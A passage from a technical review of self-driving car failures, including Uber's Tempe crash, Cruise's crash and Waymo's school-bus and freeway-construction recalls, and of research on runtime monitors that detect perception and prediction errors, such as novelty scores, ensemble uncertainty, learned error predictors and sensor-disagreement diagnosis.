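Perception seems to have worked in these cases, since the cars had already begun to yield. The failure was in prediction and the planner's priorities. Waymo mentions no onboard alarm, and there is no obvious reason one should have sounded, since the car's behavior counted as considerate under its planner's criteria.

Waymo's fleet monitoring picked up a car that slowed to 5 mph for a bus on September 22 and then continued, but engineers only later recognized this as the first known case. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped beside a school bus, drove around its front close to students who were getting off, and then passed the extended stop arm. Media coverage of the Atlanta case led NHTSA to open an investigation on October 17 (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). NHTSA reasoned that a fleet driving about two million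 miles a week had very likely done the same thing before.

Waymo's engineers found the cause that month while examining a rise in illegal school bus passes. The company installed a fix on all affected cars between November 5 and 17 and filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on December 10. It reported 12 related citations and no collisions. It also said publicly that the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

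The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing its stopped buses and asked the company to stop driving during pick-up and drop-off times. In a November 24 email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA official Topka (2025) pressed Waymo for an answer. In one case, a student was still in the road when the car went by, according to the district's letter, as reported in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. Five of the violations came after Waymo wrote to the district on November 5 about its software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. The rollout lasted until November 17, so some of the cars in those five cases may still have had the old software.

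That explanation does not work for the 2026 failures, at least one of which involved a human operator. The NTSB is investigating Austin incidents from January 12 and 14, the second of which involved a bus on a special-needs route. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) describes an Austin car that stopped behind a bus, received help from a human operator in Michigan, and then drove past while the stop arms were still out.

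On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether an earlier recall had fixed their school bus safety violations. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

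Most of the incidents could have come after the fix even if it sharply reduced their rate, because Waymo's cars probably drove far more miles in that period. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, or some 18 million miles at the pace NHTSA gives. Waymo's fleet has since grown, and it probably drove well over 100 million miles in the year after the fix. If the cars had kept passing buses at the same rate, well over four-fifths of the incidents should fall in that later period. If only slightly more than half do, the rate has dropped by more than 80%. The public version of NHTSA's filing omits the total count, so outsiders can't tell whether the rate is closer to unchanged or to that large a drop. School holidays and greater public attention also complicate the comparison.

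Waymo traced the 2025 incidents to one mechanism and removed it, but some cars continued to pass stopped school buses. Either the fix was incomplete or the cars could fail in more than one way, so even a large drop in incidents would leave NHTSA's question unanswered.

### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

Waymo extended its driverless service to freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. Two clusters of incidents led to its construction-zone recall of June 2026, which Waymo describes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, one car on April 11 and five on April 19 failed to recognize ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo's Field Safety Committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars respond to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay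 Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered freeway lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

Waymo says the cause was that the system gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognize the construction zone. The first is a planning failure, and the second is a perception failure. Waymo does not give a count for each in its recall report.

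Some passengers noticed the failures at once. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* describes a rider who expected to die. Waymo offered the rider three free rides.

Waymo reported the recall of 3,871 vehicles to NHTSA (2026) on June 12. The company began updating them on June 16 and resumed freeway driving on June 25. The new software was meant to recognize construction zones better, give them more weight, and slow the car when it detects that the car may be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help.

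On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a video in which an officer swerves in front of the car to make it slow down.

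The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on November 11. It cited "recurring incursions" into zones with workers and equipment, and called them an "imminent hazard to public safety," according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The department's spokesperson told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the new incidents followed restrictions and corrective actions from May. Before it lifts the order, the DMV wants evidence that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

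Waymo answered that the Route 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions, and called them "largely isolated." It paused driverless freeway trips in its other markets, a step the DMV had no power to order. On November 19, the company filed two more recalls, which The Machine Record summarizes. One covers cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Waymo was still developing the remedy for that recall. The other covers cars at intersections where a person is directing traffic.

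The lack of collisions is good news, but it is weak evidence that the risk is low. The incidents in April, May and early November add up to 16 incursions. Even if none of them ended in a crash, the formula that Kalra and Paddock used for miles gives an upper limit of about 17% on the risk of a crash per incursion, at 95% confidence. The real risk may be far lower, since Waymo's cars still brake for people and equipment in a closed lane. But 16 cases are too few to establish that, and workers on foot have little protection if the risk is higher.

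### Sorting the failures

The Tempe crash was mainly a case of unstable perception. The Cruise crash came from a wrong estimate of the vehicle's own situation, and the Waymo cases were mostly ordinary scenes that the cars handled wrongly. These categories overlap, since Uber's software also lacked proper provision for jaywalkers, who are a normal part of traffic, and the Phoenix cars failed to recognize signs, which is a perception problem. The grouping is still useful because each kind of failure leaves different evidence on board. The conclusions below about monitors are inferences from the published timelines, not results of tests on these cars.

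In Tempe, the car's software had changed its label for a single object at least five times by 2.6 seconds before the impact. A monitor that counted label changes could have raised an alarm then, and so could one that ignored the labels and compared the object's successive positions. Under Uber's own limits, the brakes would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach full force, during which the car would have covered about 26 meters. It would have needed another 16 meters to stop, for a total of 42. The car was about 48 meters from Herzberg at that moment, so if it had braked at once, it would have stopped only about 6 meters short of her.

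Such an alarm could often sound needlessly, since the labels on distant objects probably change often in normal driving. Uber had already delayed its cars' braking to avoid false alarms. Limiting the alarm to objects with changing labels that are also moving toward the car's lane would help, but measuring how much would require Uber's logs from ordinary driving.

The Cruise car had already detected a collision, so an alarm that something was wrong would not have helped. A useful monitor would have had to check the car's classification of the crash as a side collision. That is a poor explanation when a person was close to the front of the car just before the impact and the sensors then lost track of her. A simpler rule might also have worked: after any contact that could involve a person, the car stays still until a human has checked the cameras. This rule does not require the car to identify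 the collision correctly, but it would leave some cars blocking a lane after trivial bumps.

The school bus failures are harder for most monitors to catch. A stopped school bus is a familiar sight, so a detector of unfamiliar input would probably not have raised an alarm, and nothing in Waymo's account suggests that the cars' calculations were unstable. A check on the car's plan looks more promising. An engineer can write the rule "do not move off while the stop arm is out", and a separate program could reject any plan that breaks it. This check would work only if the perception system had correctly reported the arm, as it probably had in the 2025 cases that Waymo explained.

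The same idea would catch only some of the freeway cases. A rule against crossing a line of cones could have stopped a planner that detected the cones but prioritized something else, but it could not have helped the cars in Phoenix that did not recognize the signs, because a rule can't apply to something the car hasn't recognized. Waymo's June update already instructed cars to slow down when they might be in a construction zone, which is close to a runtime monitor with a fallback. In November, that instruction either did not trigger or did not keep the cars out of the construction zones.

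The freeway incidents came in clusters: five cars in Phoenix on one day, seven in the Bay Area on another, and three on Route 101. No single car could detect this pattern. If Waymo had recognized the first incursion quickly, it could have rerouted the other cars. That would not have protected the first car, but it could have spared some of those behind it without requiring them to interpret the cones.

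## Unfamiliar inputs, uncertainty and predicted error

Researchers have studied three warning signals for a single perception or prediction model: its input is unlike its training data, its output is uncertain, or a second model trained on recorded errors predicts another one. Each can occur without the other two, though people often treat them as the same thing. A detector of unfamiliar input would probably have missed the school bus failures.

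### Three signals that can come apart

Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that is trained on summer images and then used on people in winter clothes. If one of them is close, well lit and in full view, the detector may well find the person with high confidence despite the unfamiliar heavy coat. A second model that predicts the detector's errors would then have no basis for predicting a miss, and an alarm triggered by the unfamiliar coat would be a false positive.

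A prediction model can be uncertain even in a scene that was common in its training data. For example, a car may be waiting at a junction, without signaling, in a lane where drivers can go straight or turn right. A good model gives each path a probability of about one-half. If researchers count an error only when no predicted path comes close to the real one, they should not expect an error here, even though the model is uncertain.

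The most worrying case is a familiar scene that the model gets wrong with high confidence. For example, a lidar detector on a busy street might find a dozen parked cars, all with high scores, and miss a cyclist between two of them. The street is familiar, and the scores don't reflect the miss because only detected objects have scores. A second model might still flag the scene if it had learned that misses are common in crowded scenes with partly hidden objects.

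In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tried to identify frames with missed objects in nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, by ranking frames by how low the detector's highest confidence score was. The ranking did worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.436. They think this is probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects, and so have a higher top score.

All three signals can also be absent when the model is wrong. For instance, it might confidently misread an ordinary scene in a way that researchers never saw when they recorded its errors.

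In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) use the term *model scope* for the inputs a particular model handles correctly. The scope includes some unfamiliar inputs and excludes some familiar ones. They would reserve "out-of-distribution monitor" for monitors that examine only the input. Many published detectors with that name examine the network's internal features, so an alarm could result from an unfamiliar input or from the network processing a familiar one badly.

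### Measuring unfamiliarity

An input can be unfamiliar in appearance, as when fog or sensor noise degrades an image, or in content, as when an object belongs to no category in the training data. Prediction models also receive inputs with unfamiliar content, such as the new road layouts, traffic densities and driving norms that Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025) mention in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*.

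A common approach is to estimate how densely the training data fill each region of the network's feature space. Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, did this in four steps:

1. They trained a prediction model. Its encoder turns each road user's recent movement, together with the neighbors and lanes nearby, into a list of 128 numbers, h.
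2. They froze the encoder and ran it on the training data, which produced a cloud of points in a 128-dimensional space.
3. They fitted a density q to the cloud. It was a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of six bell-shaped distributions, each with its own center and spread.
4. They scored each new case as −log q(h), the negative log likelihood. A high score means that few training examples had similar features.

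For a single one-dimensional bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a value of 0 scores about 0.9 and a value of 3 scores about 5.4. The fitting uses no information about the model's errors, so the method does not ensure that a high score goes with a wrong prediction.

Other methods replace the density with something simpler, such as the distance to the nearest training examples. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) records which neurons near the output are on or off for every training example that the network classified correctly. At runtime, its monitor flags any pattern that differs too much from all the recorded ones. In the paper's example, a network classifies a scooter as a car, and the monitor flags the decision because no training example produced that pattern.

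Dario and colleagues compared an input check with a feature monitor on a system for aircraft rather than cars, a detector that finds runways in images taken during landing. The detector made errors on 20% of 2,212 ordinary test images. The input check measures an image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejects the image if any value is extreme compared with the training images. It rejected 19% of the test images, and the detector had made errors on about 21% of those, so the check was scarcely better than rejecting images at random. The feature monitor rejected 11% of the images, and the detector had made errors on about 38% of those.

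The results reversed when Dario and colleagues corrupted the images. With a medium amount of random noise, the detector failed on 60% of images. The input check caught every failure, but only by rejecting every image, including the 40% that the detector handled correctly. The feature monitor caught about one failure in 16. It examines the features of each runway that the detector reports, so it probably had nothing to examine when noise hid the runway completely. The missed cyclist presented the same difficulty, because an object that the detector doesn't report has no score.

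### Uncertainty from chance and from missing knowledge

A prediction can be uncertain because the outcome depends on something the sensors cannot measure, such as whether the driver ahead intends to turn. More training data of the same kind would not remove this *data uncertainty*. A prediction can also be uncertain because the model trained on too few similar cases. More examples of such cases would reduce this *model uncertainty*.

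An *ensemble*, a group of models that do the same job, can separate the two. Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Failure Detection for Motion Prediction of Autonomous Driving*, trained five copies of a prediction model, each with different random starting values and a different order of training examples. The copies usually agree where the training data determine the answer, but they tend to diverge where the data are sparse, because their answers then depend more on those random differences.

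Each copy gives probabilities for four maneuvers: going straight, turning left, turning right and stopping. The spread of a set of probabilities p is its *entropy*, H(p) = −Σ p ln p, which is zero when one maneuver has all the probability. With K copies, the calculation is:

- total uncertainty = H(the average of p₁ to p_K)
- data uncertainty = the average of H(p₁) to H(p_K)
- model uncertainty = total uncertainty − data uncertainty

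The table works this out for two copies that choose between going straight and turning right.

| Case | Copy 1, straight / right | Copy 2, straight / right | Total | Data | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both find the choice open | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Confident disagreement | 99% / 1% | 1% / 99% | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| Confident agreement | 99% / 1% | 99% / 1% | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

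If the driver turns right in the last case, both copies are wrong but every uncertainty score is low. Adding copies does not help if they all learned the same mistake from the same data.

On SinD, a dataset of more than 13,000 recorded movements at an intersection in China, these scores separated wrong maneuver predictions from correct ones well. Total uncertainty reached an AUROC of 0.911, data uncertainty 0.903 and model uncertainty 0.864. The simplest score, based only on the highest averaged probability, did best at 0.918. Scores from a single copy of the model reached about 0.87, so the ensemble helped.

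Shao and colleagues then tested the same models at intersections in Bulgaria and the United States. Average model uncertainty rose from 0.068 in China to 0.100 in Bulgaria and 0.148 in the United States, as it should in unfamiliar places. Yet at all three sites it was worse than the other scores at indicating which predictions were wrong. The AUROC for total uncertainty stayed at 0.91 in Bulgaria and fell to 0.79 in the United States.

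Shao and colleagues measured the uncertainty of a predicted path by how widely the predicted positions spread. They discarded the most uncertain predictions step by step and scored how much the average error of the rest fell, from 0 for random discarding to 1 for perfect discarding. An ensemble of the predictor Trajectron++ scored 0.78 on one common error measure. An ensemble of another predictor, PGP, scored only 0.27, even though PGP led a public leaderboard on almost every accuracy measure when it appeared. PGP samples many paths and then clusters them, which may be why the spread of its output predicts its error poorly. Engineers therefore have to test an uncertainty score on the predictor they intend to use.

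Five copies also take about five times the computation. *Dropout* requires training only one network. The software runs each input several times, switching off a different random part of the network each time, and treats the results as if they came from an ensemble. *Evidential* networks estimate their uncertainty in one run. Shao and colleagues' version matched the ensemble's AUROC at 0.912, but its accuracy after discarding uncertain cases was lower, possibly because the extra training objective made the predictor less accurate.

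### Training a second model on recorded errors

Researchers use the word *introspection* for several kinds of self-monitoring. In the most direct kind, they run a trained model on labeled data, compare its output with the labels, and mark each frame as an error or a success. Unseen data is preferable because the model makes unusually few errors on data it was trained on. They then train a second model to predict those marks from either the raw input or the first model's internal activations. On the road, where there are no labels, the second model's output serves as the alarm score.

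In early work on this idea, Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) flew a drone through a forest with a single forward camera, as described in *Introspective Perception*. A second model learned to predict the vision system's failures from the images and the motion between them, without using anything from inside that system. In training, its target for each image was the share of possible flight paths that the single-camera system had correctly judged to be clear or blocked, based on distances from a stereo camera pair. It predicted errors better than the vision system's own variance estimates did. When its score passed 0.5, the drone shifted position for three seconds to get a better view, and it flew more than 1,000 meters on average before a pilot had to step in. The drone flew at only 1.5 meters a second, which left far more time to react than a car would have.

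In *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment* (2020), Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub applied the method to road images. They measured a detector's accuracy on each frame and marked the worst frames as failures. Their monitor took as input the mean, maximum and standard deviation of each channel in the last layer of the detector's *backbone*, the part of the network that extracts features. Its AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.90 on two public collections of driving images, KITTI and BDD, compared with 0.32 to 0.67 for the detector's average confidence score. A follow-up, *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (2020), estimated accuracy over a sliding window of images because estimates for single frames can cause needless alarms.

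An average over a frame can hide one missed person among many correctly detected cars, so later researchers often marked a frame as an error if the detector missed any object. In *Run-time Introspection of 2D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024) trained a monitor on the final backbone layer's activations instead of on hand-picked statistics. For lidar detectors, *Run-Time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, 2024) reports that using earlier layers detects errors better but takes more computation.

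### Density and error regression on the same predictor

Wiederer and colleagues compared a density model and an error predictor directly by attaching both to the same frozen encoder. The error predictor was a small network trained to estimate how far the predicted paths would be from the real one. They used Shifts, a dataset whose training scenes come from Moscow in dry weather. About 27% of the test scenes have rain or snow or come from other cities, such as Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv.

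The second column of the table shows how well each score separated those shifted scenes from the rest. The third summarizes in one number the average prediction error as the highest-scoring cases are discarded, where lower is better.

| Score | Finding shifted scenes (AUROC) | Error while discarding |
|---|---|---|
| Density over features | 0.568 | 0.440 |
| Error regression | 0.523 | 0.232 |
| Predictor's own output distribution | 0.503 | 0.244 |
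| Random order | 0.500 | 0.536 |
| Perfect order | 1.000 | 0.190 |

Density was the best of the tested methods at finding shifted scenes, but its score of 0.568 was barely better than guessing. This may be partly because some scenes labelled as shifted differ little from familiar ones in the data the predictor receives, which consists of positions, speeds and lanes rather than images. The data for a snowy street may be much like the data for a dry one, and many scenes in Tel Aviv probably resemble scenes in Moscow.

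Error regression was far better at ranking errors, as expected, since it was trained on them. Even a perfect detector of shifted scenes would have predicted error poorly here, because the average error was only about 20% larger in those scenes (1.23 meters against 1.03). The predictor's own output distribution ranked errors almost as well as the regression and needed no second model, so an engineer who only wants to rank errors should probably try it first.

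### Results from 2026

Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, tested several introspection methods on camera images under the same conditions. Their own monitor combines features from four backbone layers and learns how much weight to give each. The table gives the AUROC for finding frames in which the detector, either DETR or Faster R-CNN, missed at least one vehicle or person.

| Detector and dataset | Confidence scores | Last layer only | Four layers |
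|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, KITTI | 0.854 | 0.891 | 0.912 |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0.735 | 0.793 | 0.842 |
| DETR, BDD100K | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.805 |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 0.701 | 0.697 | 0.716 |

Internal features clearly helped on KITTI. On BDD100K, which has more varied weather and lighting, the last layer did slightly worse than confidence scores, and using all four layers added only about one percentage point. The monitor here learned to use the confidence scores, which may explain why they did better than the untrained ranking in *TRIM*. Some of the false alarms on KITTI were also harmless because the detector had correctly found distant vehicles or a bicycle that the human labelers had left out.

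TRIM monitors a lidar detector and counts a frame as an error if the detector misses any road user in a corridor 50 meters long and 11 meters wide ahead of the car. This criterion is a rough proxy for whether the miss would affect the car's plan. About 15% of the test frames were errors. TRIM computes five statistics for each channel in two backbone layers and feeds the statistics from four consecutive frames, covering 1.5 seconds, to a small network. Its AUROC was 0.704, compared with 0.686 for one frame at a time and 0.617 for the distance to the nearest training examples.

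The monitor does outperform the novelty score, but it would be hard to use alone. To catch 80% of the error frames, it has to flag half of the harmless ones, and only about 22% of its alarms are then correct. To catch 95%, it has to flag 76% of the harmless frames. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore propose it as a supporting signal rather than a standalone safety mechanism.

A monitor can also use knowledge from outside the detector. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) uses DINO, a large vision model that learned general image features without labels. The monitor converts the features of DINO and of a person detector, YOLOv8, into two lists of 64 numbers and measures the angle between them. Training makes the angle small when YOLOv8 finds every person in an image and large when it misses someone.

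YOLOv8 alone found 64.3% of the people in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. With a monitor trained on failures and thresholds set to reject 5% of the safe images, it found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted. Three novelty scores raised the figure only to about 65%, which is strong evidence that training on failures matters.

Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, offer another outside reference. Zimmermann and colleagues describe a failure detector called DECIDER that compares an image with written attributes of each class to produce a second prediction. Text could help with objects that are rare in driving data but easy to describe. However, someone has to define the descriptions in advance, and Zimmermann and colleagues chose DINO partly to avoid this.

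### When new errors differ from old ones

A monitor that learns from past errors is useful only if future errors resemble them. Rahman and colleagues tested this with two datasets, KITTI and BDD, by training both the detector and the monitor on one and running them on the other. When they trained on KITTI and tested on BDD, the monitor's AUROC was 0.83 to 0.86, slightly higher than when they trained and tested on BDD. It fell to between 0.59 and 0.70 when they trained on BDD and tested on KITTI.

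This result is puzzling, since one would expect the monitor with more varied training data to transfer better. Perhaps a detector trained on KITTI fails on dark or rainy BDD images in ways that are easy to recognize. Two datasets are too few to tell, but they do show that a good score on familiar roads does not guarantee a good score elsewhere.

Zimmermann and colleagues found a similar limit when they kept their COCO threshold and tested the monitor on cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and bad weather. The detector found 34.2% of the people in the images the monitor accepted, compared with 32.8% for the best novelty score, so the monitor's lead shrank from 19 percentage points to 1.4. On sketches, the novelty score ViM did better than the monitor, 34.1% to 29.5%. In bad weather, which matters much more for driving, the monitor still led, 71.4% to 68.3%.

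The results on Shifts are more encouraging. Among the shifted scenes alone, error regression scored 0.272 on the discarding measure and density scored 0.462, so what the regression had learned from dry weather in Moscow remained useful in other cities and weather. The change was mild, though, as the small rise in average error shows. These results suggest that past errors predict new ones well when the old causes recur, such as crowding or partly hidden objects, but poorly when the cause is new.

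The labels also limit which errors the monitor can learn to predict. If a dataset has no category for dogs, a frame in which the detector misses a dog counts as a success, and the monitor is trained to treat such frames as safe. More examples with the same labels would reinforce the mistake. A density model might flag the dog because it does not depend on those labels. The recorded errors also come from one version of one detector, so engineers have to recheck the monitor, and perhaps retrain it, whenever they update the detector.

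Using both kinds of monitor is reasonable, but it increases false alarms as well as correct ones. On Dario and colleagues' ordinary runway images, the input check and the feature monitor each caught about 20% of the errors. Together they caught 35%, but they also rejected a quarter of the images the detector had handled correctly.

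## Disagreement between sensors and modules

When a lidar detector confidently misses a cyclist on a familiar street, a monitor that checks only that detector has little evidence of the error. If the camera detector reports the cyclist, comparing the two detectors' object lists reveals the disagreement immediately and requires no recorded errors, but a single comparison is not enough to determine which list is wrong.

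### From failed tests to faulty modules

Antonante and colleagues developed a method for combining many such comparisons. Engineers first list *failure modes*, the specific ways each module or output can be wrong. For example, a camera detector's list of obstacles can omit, misplace or misclassify an obstacle. At any moment each failure mode is active or inactive, and the monitor must infer which are active.

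It does this using *diagnostic tests*, each of which returns pass or fail. The *scope* of a test is the set of failure modes it checks. A test that compares the number of obstacles in the camera and lidar lists has two failure modes in its scope: a wrong camera count and a wrong lidar count. Other tests have only one, such as a test of whether the car's estimated motion is physically possible. An out-of-distribution detector can also serve as a test. The *syndrome* is the set of all test outcomes at one moment.

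A *diagnostic graph* links each failure mode to the tests that check it. It also holds prior knowledge, such as the rule that a module has failed if its output is wrong. A solver then searches for the smallest set of active failure modes consistent with these rules and every test outcome. Preferring the smallest set makes sense when faults are rare and unrelated, because two such faults seldom occur at once.

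Which sets are consistent depends on how far engineers can trust the tests. Antonante and colleagues define three models:

- An *OR* test fails exactly when at least one failure mode in its scope is active.
- A *Weak-OR* test passes when none is active and fails when some but not all are. When all are active, it can do either. This allows for two classifiers that learned from similar data and give the same wrong label.
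- A *Weaker-OR* test passes when none is active and can do either in every other case.

### Three sensors and a shared miss

A monitor compares the obstacle lists from the camera, lidar and radar in pairs and looks for the smallest explanation for any disagreement. The table shows the outcomes for a real obstacle in an area that all three sensors cover, when the sensors that miss it agree with each other.

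| What happens | Camera–lidar | Camera–radar | Lidar–radar | Smallest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sensor misses it | Pass | Pass | Pass | No fault |
| Camera misses it | Fail | Fail | Pass | Camera |
| Lidar misses it | Fail | Pass | Fail | Lidar |
| Lidar and radar miss it | Fail | Fail | Pass | Camera (wrong) |
| All three miss it | Pass | Pass | Pass | No fault (wrong) |

When only the camera misses an obstacle, the tests comparing it with lidar and with radar both fail, and the monitor correctly identifies the camera as faulty. When lidar and radar both miss the obstacle, the same two tests fail, so the monitor again identifies the camera as faulty, although it is the only sensor that was right. If the car then ignored its camera, it would lose its only record of the obstacle. A more cautious response, such as slowing down whenever any test fails, would still work because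 the monitor has correctly detected that something is wrong. If all three sensors miss the obstacle, they agree with one another and the monitor detects no fault.

### How many faults a system can identify

Antonante and colleagues call a diagnostic graph *κ-diagnosable* if the test outcomes always correctly identify every active failure mode when at most κ (kappa) are active. This requires that two different sets of up to κ faults never produce the same set of outcomes. The three-sensor example is 1-diagnosable. It isn't 2-diagnosable, because a camera fault can produce the same outcomes as simultaneous lidar and radar faults.

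Comparing every possible set of faults takes too long in a large system. The paper's Theorem 18 provides a shortcut, which applies a 1974 result about networks of computers that test one another. It covers graphs in which every test is a Weak-OR with exactly two failure modes in its scope. A graph with N failure modes is κ-diagnosable if it meets these conditions:

1. κ is at most (N − 1)/2, so that correct outputs outnumber faulty ones.
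2. Every failure mode is in the scope of at least κ tests.
3. For every whole number q from 0 to κ − 1, take any group of N − 2κ + q failure modes. More than q failure modes outside the group must share a test with a member of it.

With three sensors (N = 3), κ can be at most 1. Each sensor takes part in two tests, which is more than κ = 1 requires. For the last condition, q is 0 and each group has one member, which shares tests with two others. All the conditions therefore hold for κ = 1.

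The last condition matters when the tests form separate clusters. Suppose a car has three sensors at the front and three at the rear, and the monitor compares them in pairs only within each end. With N = 6, the other two conditions would allow κ = 2. But for κ = 2 and q = 1, the last condition applies to groups of three, and the three front sensors share no test with anything outside their group. The guarantee for two faults therefore fails. Two front sensors that miss the same obstacle would still make the third look faulty, so doubling the number of sensors has not raised the number of faults that the monitor is guaranteed to identify.

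The theorem also relies on the number of tests, whether or not the evidence behind them is independent. Many driving stacks have a fusion module that merges the lists from separate detectors. If this module copies an error from the lidar list, the camera list will conflict with two lists that contain the same mistake.

### Probabilities and a learned version

Real tests also raise false alarms. Suppose a position test fails when two estimates differ by more than 2.5 meters. The camera places a car 1.5 meters to the left of the radar's estimate, and the lidar places it 1.5 meters to the right. Only the camera–lidar test fails. If these were Weak-OR tests, the only consistent explanation would be that all three sensors had failed, but small errors are a far more plausible explanation.

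Antonante and colleagues therefore also use probabilities. Their *Noisy-OR* model gives each test a chance of catching each active failure mode and a chance of a false alarm for each inactive one. The test passes when no such detection or false alarm occurs. If those chances are 90% and 2%, the camera–lidar test passes 96% of the time when neither list has a miss (0.98 × 0.98), 10% when one does (0.10 × 0.98), and 1% when both do (0.10 × 0.10).

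The last figure shows a weakness of this model. When two detectors miss the same obstacle, their lists match, so the test should nearly always pass, yet the formula makes a pass least likely in that case. The framework allows a separate probability for each combination of failures, which would correct the problem if the training data contained enough shared misses to estimate the probability for that case.

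The monitor combines the test probabilities with the prior probability of each failure mode in a *factor graph* and looks for the most probable combination of faults. An exact search can be slow, so Antonante and colleagues used an approximate method called belief propagation.

Prior probabilities help resolve ambiguous outcomes only if they account for failures with shared causes. Suppose the camera misses 5% of obstacles, the lidar 2% and the radar 5%. If the misses are independent, the camera is the only sensor to miss 4.7% of obstacles, and the lidar and radar both miss another 0.095% that the camera detects. Identifying the camera as faulty whenever it disagrees with the other two would then be wrong in 2% of those cases. If the radar instead misses every obstacle that the lidar misses, and each sensor's miss rate stays the same, identifying the camera would be wrong in 29% of them.

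The learned version uses a *graph neural network*, whose nodes are the failure modes and the tests. Each test node starts with its outcome, and each failure-mode node starts with how often that failure occurred in the training data. Over several rounds, every node updates its numbers using those of its neighbors, and the network then labels each failure mode active or inactive. It can learn patterns that nobody wrote into the graph, but it needs labeled examples of them.

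### The Apollo experiment

Antonante and colleagues tested these methods on obstacle detection in version 7 of Baidu's Apollo, running in the LGSVL simulator. They monitored four modules: the camera, lidar and radar detectors, and the module that fuses their obstacle lists. Each module's list had three failure modes: a missed or nonexistent obstacle, a position error above 2.5 meters, and a wrong class. Each module also had one failure mode of its own, for a total of 16. They tested each of the six pairs of lists for all three kinds of error, using 18 tests in total.

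The test for missed obstacles compares how many obstacles each sensor detects near a drivable lane, within the area both sensors cover, and fails if the counts differ. If the camera misses a pedestrian while the lidar misses a cyclist, the counts match and the test passes. The position test would probably fail instead, because it would pair the pedestrian detected by the lidar with the cyclist detected by the camera. The monitor would then detect a fault but misidentify its type.

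The ten scenarios included a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck, an overturned truck, a stationary car revealed when the car ahead changes lanes, and two turkeys in the road. They took place at different times of day and in different weather, including rain and fog. The tests ran every 0.3 seconds and produced 1,650 samples, of which 165 were for the final test.

Antonante and colleagues compared their methods with two simple rules. One marks every failure mode in the scope of a failed test as active. The other ranks the modules by reliability (radar, fusion, lidar, camera) and marks only the least reliable one in each failed test. The table shows the percentage of labels each method got right.

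| Method | All 16 labels | Outputs (12) | Modules (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.3 | 96.7 | 83.0 |
| Best graph network (GraphSAGE) | 92.8 | 96.5 | 82.0 |
| Reliability ranking | 92.4 | 94.7 | 85.6 |
| Smallest fault set | 91.1 | 93.7 | 83.2 |
| Mark everything in scope | 84.9 | 89.1 | 72.1 |

The factor graph was the most accurate overall, but it beat the reliability ranking by less than one percentage point and was worse at identifying faulty modules. (The paper's text gives the factor graph's overall accuracy as 96.72%, but the table shows that this figure is for outputs only.) Analyzing two consecutive time steps together raised the factor graph's overall accuracy only slightly, to 93.6%.

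Accuracy overstates performance here too, because most labels are inactive. Only 146 of the 1,980 output labels in the test set were active failures, so a monitor that never reported a fault would have been 92.6% accurate. On these labels, the factor graph had a precision of 85.22% and a recall of 67.12%, which means it missed about a third of the failures.

A simple rule that raises an alarm whenever any test fails was right about whether anything was wrong 89.1% of the time. The factor graph scored 88.5% when judged by its output labels and only 64.9% by its module labels, partly because it can treat a failed test as a false alarm. An engineer who only needs an alarm can reasonably start with the simple rule.

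This system is 5-diagnosable if its tests behave as ORs and 3-diagnosable if they behave as Weak-ORs. Each wrong output also makes its module count as faulty, so two detectors that miss the same obstacle produce four active failure modes, one more than the Weak-OR guarantee covers. The smallest-set search assumed Weaker-OR tests, for which diagnosability is zero because a single fault may leave every test passing.

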